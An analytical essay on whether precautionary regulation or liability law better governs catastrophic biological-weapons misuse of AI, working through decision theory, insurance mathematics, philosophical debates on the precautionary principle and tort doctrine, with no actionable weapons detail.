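# Precaution and liability for catastrophic AI misuse: the case of biological weapons

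## Two kinds of AI harm and two ways to govern them

The precautionary principle permits or requires protective action against a serious possible harm before there is scientific proof of it. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation for harm that has occurred. Lawmakers can apply either to artificial intelligence (AI), but they suit different harms. Liability suits the many AI losses that are small enough for a court to price and a company to pay. A disease outbreak that someone caused with help from an AI system would be far larger, and compensation would not undo it. Biological weapons are therefore a hard case for deciding how far governments, developers and insurers should act before harm occurs.

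### A wrong answer and an outbreak

Suppose a retailer's chatbot tells a customer that she can return a washing machine within 90 days, when the real limit is 30. She tries to return it on day 60, the shop refuses, and she loses $600. She has a screenshot and the retailer has the transcript, so a small-claims court could settle the dispute in an afternoon.

Suppose a person with a grievance uses an AI system to get past technical obstacles that would otherwise have stopped him, and releases a disease agent. The people who fall ill have never used the system and have no contract with its developer. For weeks nobody knows whether the outbreak is natural, a laboratory accident or an attack.

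| | Chatbot misinforms a customer | Outbreak caused with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The price of a purchase, a fee or a booking | Possibly thousands to millions of deaths, with economic losses in many countries |
| Reversibility | A refund repairs most of it | Deaths are permanent, and the disease may persist |
| Frequency | Common | No publicly known case |
| Who acts | A business that means no harm | A person who intends harm, with a tool that others built |
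| Who suffers | A customer of the business | Strangers to both the attacker and the developer |
| Tracing the AI's part | Easy, from the transcript | Hard: investigators must find the source, then the attacker, then the records |

The retailer's case is a commercial harm, meaning a limited and compensable loss from ordinary business use of AI. Such errors are routine. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which reviews the scientific evidence up to December 2025, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life. It finds that systems have become less likely to fabricate answers but still commonly make mistakes on complex tasks.

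An outbreak of the kind described would be a catastrophic harm, meaning one so large or irreversible that money could not repair it and the responsible party could not pay for it. COVID-19, which killed millions of people, shows the scale. George (2023) testified to the US House of Representatives for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that COVID-19 showed a single disease can devastate the world, and that the United States had no plan or apparatus for determining how and why biological events begin (*Statement for the Record*). The commission has since noted progress in tracing attacks but still judged the country "not fully ready" to establish responsibility for the next one, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

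Even if investigators found the attacker, they would need records of the AI system's use to learn what it contributed. CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* describes a pending lawsuit in which a man who survived an alleged poisoning bases his claim on his wife's chat logs. Similar records might not exist after an outbreak if the attacker used an "open-weight" model. Developers of such models publish the weights, the numerical values that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall these models, and that people can run them where no company is monitoring, which makes misuse harder to trace.

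The poisoning allegation also shows that misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person to cause harm, can occur at any scale, from one victim to a million. A court can at least hear one poisoned man's claim against a solvent company. Catastrophic misuse is harder to govern because it combines malice with losses larger than anyone could pay, and investigators may be unable to trace it to the person responsible.

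### What AI could add to biological misuse

Two kinds of software are relevant to the outbreak case. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that developers train on a vast body of text to produce text in reply to requests. A biological design tool is a more specialised model that researchers train on biological data such as protein or genetic sequences. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra distinguishes the two by their output, which is text for chatbots and sequences for biological tools.

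A language model can gather scattered literature, explain it at the reader's level and suggest why an experiment has failed. Most of this material is already on the internet, but Bengio and colleagues observe that novices can find it and put it in context faster with an AI system than with a search engine. The main worry is therefore that language models could let more people attempt what only trained specialists could attempt before. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, also considers lowered barriers the most immediate misuse risk.

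Design tools raise a different worry, about what they could help skilled people make. Researchers have used them to design working proteins and, more recently, complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that laboratory tests of the genome designs yielded 16 viable viruses. They also state that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design through experimental validation. A viable new virus is not necessarily dangerous, and they warn against treating every generated sequence as equally alarming.

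The two sorts of software also have different makers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a comparatively lightweight model can suffice in biology. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The researchers who made the count examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Bengio and colleagues cite another survey, which found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. A rule written for a handful of large companies would miss most of these tools, and the maker of a free research tool might be unable to pay damages if sued. The boundary between the two sorts of software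 is also becoming less firm, because AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can now operate specialised tools for a user who types ordinary sentences.

Neither kind of software is enough to cause an outbreak. Someone must intend the harm, have or acquire practical skill, obtain materials and equipment, and succeed at physical laboratory work. Microbiologist Michael Imperiale, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, stresses that theory is far from practice in virology, where much depends on working out what went wrong in a delicate experiment and how to fix it. Sources disagree about how much protection this gives. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says language models provide meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. Chan and colleagues conclude from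 the experimental record that AI has so far helped more with digital tasks than with physical ones, though they cite one analysis arguing that researchers overstate the barrier of hands-on knowledge.

The chance that a given person causes an outbreak is roughly the product of four chances: that he intends to cause one, that he has the knowledge if he intends it, that he gets the materials, and that the laboratory work succeeds. An AI system that doubles one of these factors doubles the product, but if another factor is close to zero, the product is still close to zero. Much of the argument over AI and biological weapons is about which factor is the small one and whether AI can change it.

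The usual measure of AI's contribution is uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with the next best resources, usually the internet alone. A chatbot's correct answer to a dangerous question adds little if a search engine would have supplied the same answer in a minute. Chan and colleagues argue that uplift also depends on who is asking. Someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a complete novice because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. An organised group can pool what its members learn, while a lone actor still has to do the physical work alone. A state programme may gain little relative to what it could already do, though a small improvement there could matter more in absolute terms. A single figure for "AI uplift" therefore means little without a description of the people and the task involved.

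As of autumn 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly attributed a mass-casualty biological attack to help from an AI system. The most explicit published statement, in Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, is that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological-weapons project or released a pathogen. That statement does not cover people who use AI as an assistant. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has described five cases of scientists whose work could have supported weapons development, but said it could not assert that they intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Because attribution is weak, the absence of a known case is also somewhat less reassuring than it sounds.

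### Acting before proof and paying afterwards

A government can act on the possibility of an attack before one happens. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layered defences before the relevant AI capabilities are undisputed or demonstrated. She is also the lead author of a RAND report that proposes nine measures, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises. They include managing access to sensitive information, disrupting access to the materials for a weapon, and strengthening public health partly as a deterrent. All of these are ex ante rules or policies, meaning that they apply before any harm. Anyone who writes such a rule has to choose a trigger, the level of evidence or capability at which the duty begins. The rule must also be proportionate, meaning that the burden of the precaution fits the size and plausibility of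 the harm. In biology, that burden also falls on vaccine and drug research, which uses the same tools and datasets.

Liability imposes an ex post duty, which applies after harm occurs. A customer harmed by a retailer's chatbot must show a loss and a link between the loss and the defendant, but not how often chatbots err. A company that expects to pay for its errors also has a reason to prevent them, without a regulator having to guess the right level of care in advance. This incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. A firm worth $1 billion loses at most $1 billion, whether it contributes to $2 billion of harm or $2 trillion. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof.

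Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Waiting does little harm with chatbot errors, because people can learn from each mistake and none is ruinous, but the conclusive evidence of a biological weapons risk might be an outbreak.

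### Odds, and the lack of them

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known or measurable, from uncertainty, where nobody has a reliable basis for odds. A retailer that reviews 100,000 chatbot conversations and finds 200 harmful errors has measured a risk of about one in 500 and can budget for it. Nobody can measure the risk of an outbreak caused with AI help in this way, because there is no series of past events to count.

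Researchers cannot easily fill the gap with experiments. Bengio and colleagues write that a realistic test of AI help with weapons development might breach national security law or international treaties, and that its results might be dangerous to publish. Researchers therefore often test harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and much of the other relevant data is classified. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether the resulting evaluations understate or overstate the danger. Some of the uncertainty will therefore remain even with more research funding.

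The same distinction affects how insurers set prices. An insurer charges a premium, a fixed payment for covering certain losses, and sets a limit, the most it will pay. Suppose 10,000 retailers buy cover, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $50,000 loss from its chatbot. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $5 million, or $500 per retailer. If the losses are independent, meaning that one retailer's loss doesn't change the chance of another's, the number of claims will fall between about 80 and 120 in roughly 95 years out of 100. A premium of $650 brings in $6.5 million, which is enough to pay the claims in nearly every year.

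Now suppose the losses are correlated, meaning that they tend to happen together. All 10,000 retailers use the same underlying model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that costs each of them $50,000. The expected loss is still $5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 million in a bad one, against the same $6.5 million in premiums. In general, if the loss on each of *n* policies has variance σ² and any two losses have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is σ²[(1 − ρ)/*n* + ρ]. Selling more policies shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second.

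Commercial harms can also be hard to insure. Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents built on one base model may fail in correlated ways, although evidence from deployed systems is limited. An outbreak would be a more extreme case, with claims for deaths, medical care, cancelled travel and closed businesses arriving together in many countries. Insurers normally pass part of their largest losses to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Reinsurance works well when losses are independent, such as an earthquake in one country and a storm in another, but a pandemic could hit both countries and the reinsurer's investments at once. A coverage limit would cap what the insurer pays, but victims or the state would bear the losses above it.

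Not knowing the probability of a catastrophe also makes insurance harder to price. For a policy with a limit of $1 billion, a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a full loss implies a premium of at least $1 million, while a one-in-a-million chance implies at least $1,000. An insurer that cannot tell which estimate is closer may charge for the higher risk or decline to offer coverage. A regulator faces the same uncertainty but must still decide whether to require safeguards.

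Does precaution suit a harm that is vast and irreversible but whose probability can't be reliably estimated? What can liability do that precaution cannot, either for this harm or for the smaller harms? And what does each approach lead regulators and insurers to examine or overlook?

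## The philosophical case for and against precaution in the face of catastrophe

Governments have written precaution into environmental policy since the 1970s, when West Germany adopted the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a forerunner of the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) reports that variations on the idea appear in at least fourteen international documents. The weaker versions only stop a government from citing scientific doubt to justify delay. The stronger versions, applied to AI, would keep a model off the market until its developer had shown it to be safe.

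### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

The philosopher Neil Manson (2002) proposed comparing such principles by their damage condition (how bad the possible harm must be), knowledge condition (how much evidence for it there must be) and remedy (what the decision-maker should then do). The table applies his scheme to the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference; the Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998; and a European Commission communication of February 2000.

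| | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponement of cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Harm to human health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
| European Commission | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health | Reasonable grounds for concern after a preliminary scientific evaluation | Proportionate measures, open to review as evidence arrives |

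Nobody wrote these texts with AI in mind, although an outbreak is plainly a harm to human health. By analogy with Rio, a developer couldn't refuse a safeguard merely because nobody had proved that its model helps attackers, but it could still refuse one that costs too much for what it achieves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a reading of Rio as an "argumentative" principle, which rules out one kind of argument but doesn't determine which policy to adopt.

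The Wingspread Statement puts the burden of proof on the developer. Critics object that nobody can prove a technology safe with certainty. Defenders answer that the developer only has to meet a set standard of evidence, which leaves open how high the standard should be. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri adds that the burden of proof affects who gathers information. A maker whose product counts as safe until an outsider shows otherwise has a reason not to look for dangers, and requiring it to demonstrate safety gives it a reason to run tests. This is an advantage of putting the burden on AI developers, who know their models better than anyone else does. But even a diligent developer can't test how malicious people will behave once they have the model.

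The Commission's version of the precautionary principle requires some scientific evidence before officials act, and it treats their measures as provisional. Reviewing these measures is especially important for AI because a filter on one company's model achieves less once anyone can download an equally capable model. Officials would then have to drop the filter or find a different precaution.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

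None of these texts contains a method for choosing among several precautions. One candidate is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Writers on precaution have found it attractive because it requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities. But it is too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5, even if the 15 is 99% likely.

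Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or such knowledge is extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
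- Those outcomes are realistic.

AI-enabled biological misuse comes close to meeting the condition on likelihoods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI systems increase overall biological risk, but forecasters do offer estimates, so ignorance isn't total. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (Steel, 2014) restates the condition more strictly, as knowing nothing about the probabilities, and misuse doesn't meet that version. Most people would accept that publishing model weights makes misuse more likely than keeping them on a monitored server, even if they can't estimate either probability.

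It is harder to settle whether the outcome is realistic. The bioethicist David Resnik separates plausibility from probability: a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a coherent mechanism, even if it is very unlikely to occur. Major developers have added safeguards to some models after they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls this a precautionary approach and describes the evidence on biological risk as limited and contested. Failing to rule out such help is weak evidence that models provide it. The better argument for plausibility is that people have made biological weapons before and that language models can explain technical work. These facts seem enough to make the threat plausible, though they don't show that it is large.

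A mass-casualty outbreak is also an unacceptable outcome, but maximin requires an alternative that avoids it. In Steel's restatement, the precaution must assure that the catastrophe will not happen, and no AI safeguard can do this. If one company withholds a model, an attacker might use another model or none at all. Withholding makes an outbreak less likely but does not change the worst possible outcome. Maximin does not factor in probability, so applied strictly, it would rank withholding, filtering and open publication as equally bad.

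The most contested condition is that further gains matter little. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This is persuasive when the gain is convenience or profit, but in biology the gains may be lives. Chan and colleagues point out that the same capabilities researchers use to analyse and engineer biological systems could be misused, and a vaccine that arrives months earlier in a natural pandemic could save many people.

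How much medicine loses depends on the precaution. Refusing to answer a narrow set of requests with few peaceful uses gives up little, so Gardiner's condition on gains may hold. Unfortunately, this refusal also offers the least assurance against an attack. Withholding a whole model from hospitals and vaccine laboratories would offer more assurance, though medicine would lose much more. A precaution that gives up little enough to meet Gardiner's condition will usually be too weak to guarantee safety.

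Steel also objects that when all of Gardiner's conditions hold, a precaution that sacrifices almost nothing is certain to prevent a catastrophe. Almost any sensible rule would recommend it, so in Steel's view such easy cases give little guidance about harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) is sceptical of Gardiner's project too, and proposes several precautionary practices, taken from navigation, in place of a single rule.

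### A release decision in numbers

An invented example shows how much the release decision depends on the missing probability. A developer has a model that could speed up vaccine research but also help an attacker. The developer can publish the weights (open release), offer the model on its own servers with filters and identity checks (guarded release), or keep it private (withholding). Benefits and losses are in the same arbitrary units.

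| Option | Benefit | Loss if an attacker is helped | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | 1,000,000 | −999,900 |
| Guarded release | 95 | 200,000 | −199,905 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that follows maximin withholds the model, whether the chance of helping an attacker is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Some writers prefer minimax regret, which compares each choice with the best choice in hindsight and minimises the largest shortfall. Here it also favours withholding, because the largest possible shortfall is 100 units of lost benefit for withholding and 199,905 units for guarded release.

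Expected value gives a different answer because it multiplies the loss by its probability, *p*. Open release is worth 100 − 1,000,000*p*, guarded release is worth 95 − 200,000*p*, and withholding is worth 0. Open release beats guarded release when 800,000*p* is less than 5, or *p* is below 6.25 in a million. Guarded release is best from there up to 95/200,000, or 475 in a million. Above that, the developer should withhold.

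The developer therefore doesn't need an exact probability. Guarded release is the right choice across a range of probabilities whose top is 76 times its bottom. If experts agree that *p* lies between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, guarded release is right despite their tenfold uncertainty. But if the credible range runs from one in a million to one in a thousand, any of the three options could be right, and research that narrowed that range would be valuable.

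The best choice also depends on how much the safeguards reduce the benefit of release. If the filters frustrated legitimate scientists enough to lower the benefit of guarded release from 95 to 80, open release would be best up to a probability of 25 in a million, four times the earlier figure. The probability at which withholding becomes best would change much less, falling from 4.75 to 4 in ten thousand.

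Expected value treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million units as equivalent to a certain loss of one unit. The philosopher Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that rational people may give bad outcomes extra weight while still counting good ones. In her theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is

worst + *r*(1 − *p*) × (best − worst),

where *p* is the probability of the worst outcome and *r* is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*q*) = *q*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. One of her illustrations of a cautious person uses *r*(*q*) = *q*². For small probabilities this roughly doubles the weight of the disaster, so both thresholds in the example fall by about half, to 3.1 in a million and 2.4 in ten thousand. That change is modest beside a thousandfold disagreement about *p*. More extreme attitudes to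 risk would move the thresholds further.

Buchak also proposes that people choosing on behalf of others whose attitudes to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could hold. This applies to the potential victims of an outbreak, who never agreed to the gamble, but also to patients waiting for a treatment. A later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), defends this kind of risk avoidance as a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown odds.

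### Keeping options open

Sunstein is the best-known critic of the general precautionary principle, but he defends narrower ones. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) supports precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians delay when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits much later. Both are reasons to do ordinary cost-benefit analysis properly. Only the third reason, the distinction between risk and uncertainty, calls for something beyond it. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* also combines a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks with close attention to costs and benefits.

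Sunstein's argument about irreversible harm is more useful for decisions about model weights. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) compares precaution against such harm to buying an option, because regulators who lack information accept some loss now so that they can still prevent the harm later. The idea goes back to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that reversible choices have extra value when people expect to learn more. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers preserves this option, which it would lose by publishing the weights.

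The release example can show the size of this effect. Suppose that *p* is equally likely to be zero or one in 100,000, that the developer will learn which in a year, and that all benefits and losses accrue evenly over two years. Open release now is worth 100 − 5 = 95 on average, and two years of guarded release are worth 95 − 1 = 94, so open release is the better of these two options. But the developer can also guard the model for a year and then publish it only if *p* is zero. The first year is then worth 47. The second is worth 50 if *p* is zero and 46.5 if it is not, for an average of 48.25. The total is 95.25, so waiting is the best choice even for a developer that is not averse to risk.

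The gain is small, and it disappears if the developer gets no new tests or data during the year, because the delay then only postpones the same decision. Failing to act can also be irreversible. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke make this point about greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. The deaths of people while a treatment is held back are also permanent.

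### Ruin and fat tails

Some defenders of precaution think any calculation of this kind is a mistake when survival is at stake. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, treat the problem as one of ruin, meaning total, irreversible failure. A gamble with a small risk of ruin may look reasonable once, but repeating it indefinitely makes ruin almost certain. If each year carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, the probability of surviving *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries.

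Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary principle for irreversible harms that spread through connected systems, and leave local, recoverable harms with independent causes to ordinary risk management. Where the principle applies, they would forbid an action until its safety is nearly certain. A contagious disease spreads through connected systems, and its possible death toll has no obvious upper limit short of the whole population.

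It is less certain that an outbreak would lead to ruin. Societies recovered from COVID-19. An engineered disease could be much worse, but the mathematics can't establish that it would be ruinous, so that claim needs a separate argument. The calculation also assumes that the danger never declines. If a 1% annual risk halves every year as vaccines and detection improve, the total risk over all future years is about 2%. And if ruin is treated as infinitely bad, as Taleb and colleagues allow, any option with some chance of ruin has an infinitely negative expected value. Withholding one AI model still leaves some chance of ruin from other sources, so withholding and release have the same expected value, and the calculation can't show that withholding is better.

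The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related result in 2009 while studying climate change. People who must infer the range of possible outcomes from limited data should use estimates with "fat tails", meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption about how badly people would suffer if they lost nearly everything, and found that the expected loss was infinite. To get a finite answer, an analyst has to cap the losses, and the answer depends heavily on the cap.

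Suppose an outbreak kills at least 1,000 people, with a 10% chance of more than 10,000 deaths, a 1% chance of more than 100,000, and so on in the same proportion. If an analyst caps the toll at one million, the average is about 7,900 deaths. If she caps it at eight billion, roughly the world's population, the average is about 16,900. Outbreaks above one million deaths have only a 0.1% chance of occurring, yet they account for more than half of the higher figure. She could learn little about outbreaks that large from past ones.

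The death toll can't exceed the human population, so Weitzman's theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending on prevention. It does show that an average that looks precise can depend mostly on a guess about the extremes. A regulator who receives such an average should ask how it changes when the analyst assumes a different maximum death toll.

### Can a precaution forbid itself?

Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it gives no direction. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. He thinks the principle seems workable only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They feel losses more sharply than missed gains, consider nature benign, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, and ignore the wider effects of regulation. In the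 case of AI, an attacker with a chatbot is easier to imagine than a vaccine that nobody developed because a model was unavailable.

The release example has the same flaw, because it assumes that nothing bad can happen if the developer withholds the model. Suppose instead that a natural pandemic is possible, that withholding would delay the vaccine and cause a loss of 300,000 units, and that either form of release would prevent this loss. Assume too that the pandemic and the attack never coincide. The worst total under withholding is now −300,000, compared with −199,905 under guarded release. A developer that follows maximin therefore switches from withholding to guarded release, although the danger from the attacker is unchanged.

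One reply is to set a minimum level of evidence, so that remote dangers don't count. Steel shows that this isn't enough, because the evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm may also meet that minimum. Another reply is to consider only the danger the precaution is meant to prevent. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and some philosophers would set aside the possibility that resistant bacteria will spread. Steel rejects this as well, since people who write guidelines on antibiotics obviously should consider resistance.

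His own solution is to define proportionality more exactly. It has two parts:

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass this test, decision-makers should prefer the less costly.

One possible precautionary rule is "if there is some scientific evidence that a measure could contribute to mass deaths, avoid it". If there is such evidence for both releasing a medical model and withholding it, the rule forbids both and fails the consistency test. A regulator could look for a precaution that avoids the conflict, perhaps by giving vaccine researchers full access and restricting everyone else. If several arrangements pass the test, the regulator should choose the cheapest. The regulator could also raise the standard of evidence, provided that the new standard doesn't allow uncertainty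 to justify endless delay.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but reasonable regulators could still disagree about whether the danger of slower vaccine research is as well supported as the danger of misuse. Steel's test at least requires them to apply the same standard of evidence to both.

Critics also argue that a principle weak enough to avoid paralysis is trivial, because no sensible person demands complete certainty before acting. Steel replies that even a weak principle rules out decision methods that stall without reliable probabilities, such as conventional cost-benefit analysis. He also argues from past cases that governments delayed too long far more often than they overreacted. Many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation, or only a mild, reversible measure such as a warning label on products containing saccharin.

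The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) objected more formally that no serious version of the precautionary principle is compatible with some reasonable conditions on rational choice. Roughly, he assumes that a precautionary decision-maker prefers any option that makes a fatal outcome less likely. This conflicts with the idea that a small enough reduction in a fatal risk might not be worth a large enough sacrifice elsewhere. The economist Alan Randall responds that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and some knowledge of their relative likelihood. He says these conditions are ideal for ordinary risk management, but the principle exists for situations where they fail.

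Randall's reply is only partly convincing for AI, because developers and regulators know something about relative likelihoods, as the comparison between open and guarded release shows. Peterson's argument is therefore a good reason not to give safety absolute priority. It is a much weaker objection to versions of precaution that allow trade-offs, such as Steel's, or to Buchak's alternative.

### Very small probabilities

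If a possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can dominate a decision. Manson compares the strongest form of precaution with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies a precaution, someone can always object that the precaution itself might lead to catastrophe. For example, a safeguard on an AI model might delay the one discovery that would have saved humanity. If neither possibility needs evidence, this is as strong a reason to reject the safeguard as a possible biological attack is to adopt it.

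Most defenders of precaution therefore require plausibility. Resnik's version calls for reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, the Parrott Lab, a plant-genetics group at the University of Georgia, accuses Taleb and colleagues of describing a path to global famine that ignores biological constraints. If that criticism is right, the mathematics of ruin does not apply, because a calculation about repeated risks needs a mechanism that could produce the harm. For AI misuse, the corresponding questions are whether a real person could complete each stage of an attack and whether the model would help at the stages where people usually fail.

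A numerical cut-off is less satisfactory. Suppose regulators ignore any model whose chance of contributing to a catastrophe is below one in a million. A thousand models just under the limit would together create a risk of almost one in a thousand if their risks were independent. This is a practical concern in biology, where there are already more than a thousand AI tools. A cut-off also treats two almost identical risks differently if they fall on opposite sides of it.

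Randall instead proposes a sliding scale, in which stronger evidence and a more serious threat justify a stronger remedy. Regulators can accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to reveal more about the danger. They would need little evidence to require a developer to test its model, but much more to impose a permanent ban. This approach seems to suit AI better than acting on any possibility of harm or setting a fixed numerical threshold, although it gives officials more discretion.

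### Controlling models or building resilience

Participants in the AI debate also disagree about where precautions should apply. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that precautionary risk frameworks are poorly suited to generative AI. It describes large language models as a different kind of computing from the "big data" systems that regulators designed those frameworks for, and prefers rules for specific applications to general rules for the technology. It also repeats the common complaint that precaution can distort priorities, protect established firms and stifle innovation.

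Rules for applications make sense for commercial harms. A bank that uses a model to assess loans is an identifiable business with a known purpose, so a regulator can inspect it. A person planning an attack won't register his application, so rules for legitimate deployers would not cover him, though regulators could still control the physical stages of the attack, such as the purchase of dangerous materials. AEI's argument is therefore weaker for catastrophic misuse than for ordinary business use.

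*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a stronger case against controlling models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover. They argue that restrictions meant to stop powerful models from spreading will be hard to enforce as more people learn to build them, and would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the defences against misuse downstream of the model, where attackers try to do harm. In biology, that suggests better disease surveillance, faster vaccine production and stronger hospitals.

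Unlike filters on a chatbot, these measures also help against natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks that involve no AI. Chisholm and Clarke recommend "dual purpose" precautions of this sort, which are useful even if the feared harm never occurs. Resilience is in that sense a form of precaution, so Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to restrictions on models.

Supporters of restrictions doubt that downstream defences would be sufficient or ready in time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that deregulation makes catastrophic biological misuse more plausible and harder to contain, and calls for screening and audits before deployment and recall procedures afterwards. Since nobody can recall published weights, the case for screening before release is strongest for open-weight models.

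Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI even if the probability of disaster is uncertain. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on the right to life, which they argue obliges states to protect people from serious threats. They write about human extinction caused by AI. The duty may be easier to defend for biological misuse because that danger is more familiar, but an outbreak might not threaten extinction, and its immediate cause would be a private attacker.

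The most doubtful premise is that the precautionary principle is legally binding. Sunstein quotes legal scholars who found opinion divided on whether it had become binding custom, and an American official who in 2002 compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. Even if states have a duty to act, they could try to fulfil it with hospitals and vaccines as well as rules for AI developers.

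To replace those rules, resilience would have to greatly reduce the losses from an attack. In the release example, if better outbreak response cut those losses by 90%, both thresholds would rise tenfold. Open release would be best up to 62.5 in a million, and withholding would be best only above 47.5 in ten thousand. A government could then tolerate much more open publication. But vaccine factories and surveillance networks take years to build, and a developer that publishes weights before these defenses exist can't take the weights back if the work falls behind.

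## Liability law in theory and in the courts

Liability law lets a company choose its own level of safety, then makes it pay for the harm it causes. Most of the relevant law is tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation even if they have no contract with whoever injured them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that tort law already covers AI developers, without any new AI statute, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

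Liability is supposed to make companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a retailer's chatbot makes 200 harmful errors a year, each costs a customer $600, and every customer claims. The retailer pays $120,000. A $50,000 review system that halves the errors would save it $60,000 in claims, so the retailer buys it. If the same system cost $70,000, the retailer would rightly decline it, because it would cost more than the harm it prevented.

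### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under the test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than *PL*, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Juries rarely make this calculation, and courts also consider safety statutes, industry standards and expert evidence. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a company releases a powerful model without testing its potential for misuse or adding reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to create a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The worm's victims would have to show that a careful developer would have done more.

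Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Courts apply it to a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in a populated area. If courts treated the release of a powerful AI model as abnormally dangerous, the developer would have to compensate people harmed by its misuse even if the model's safeguards were the best in the industry.

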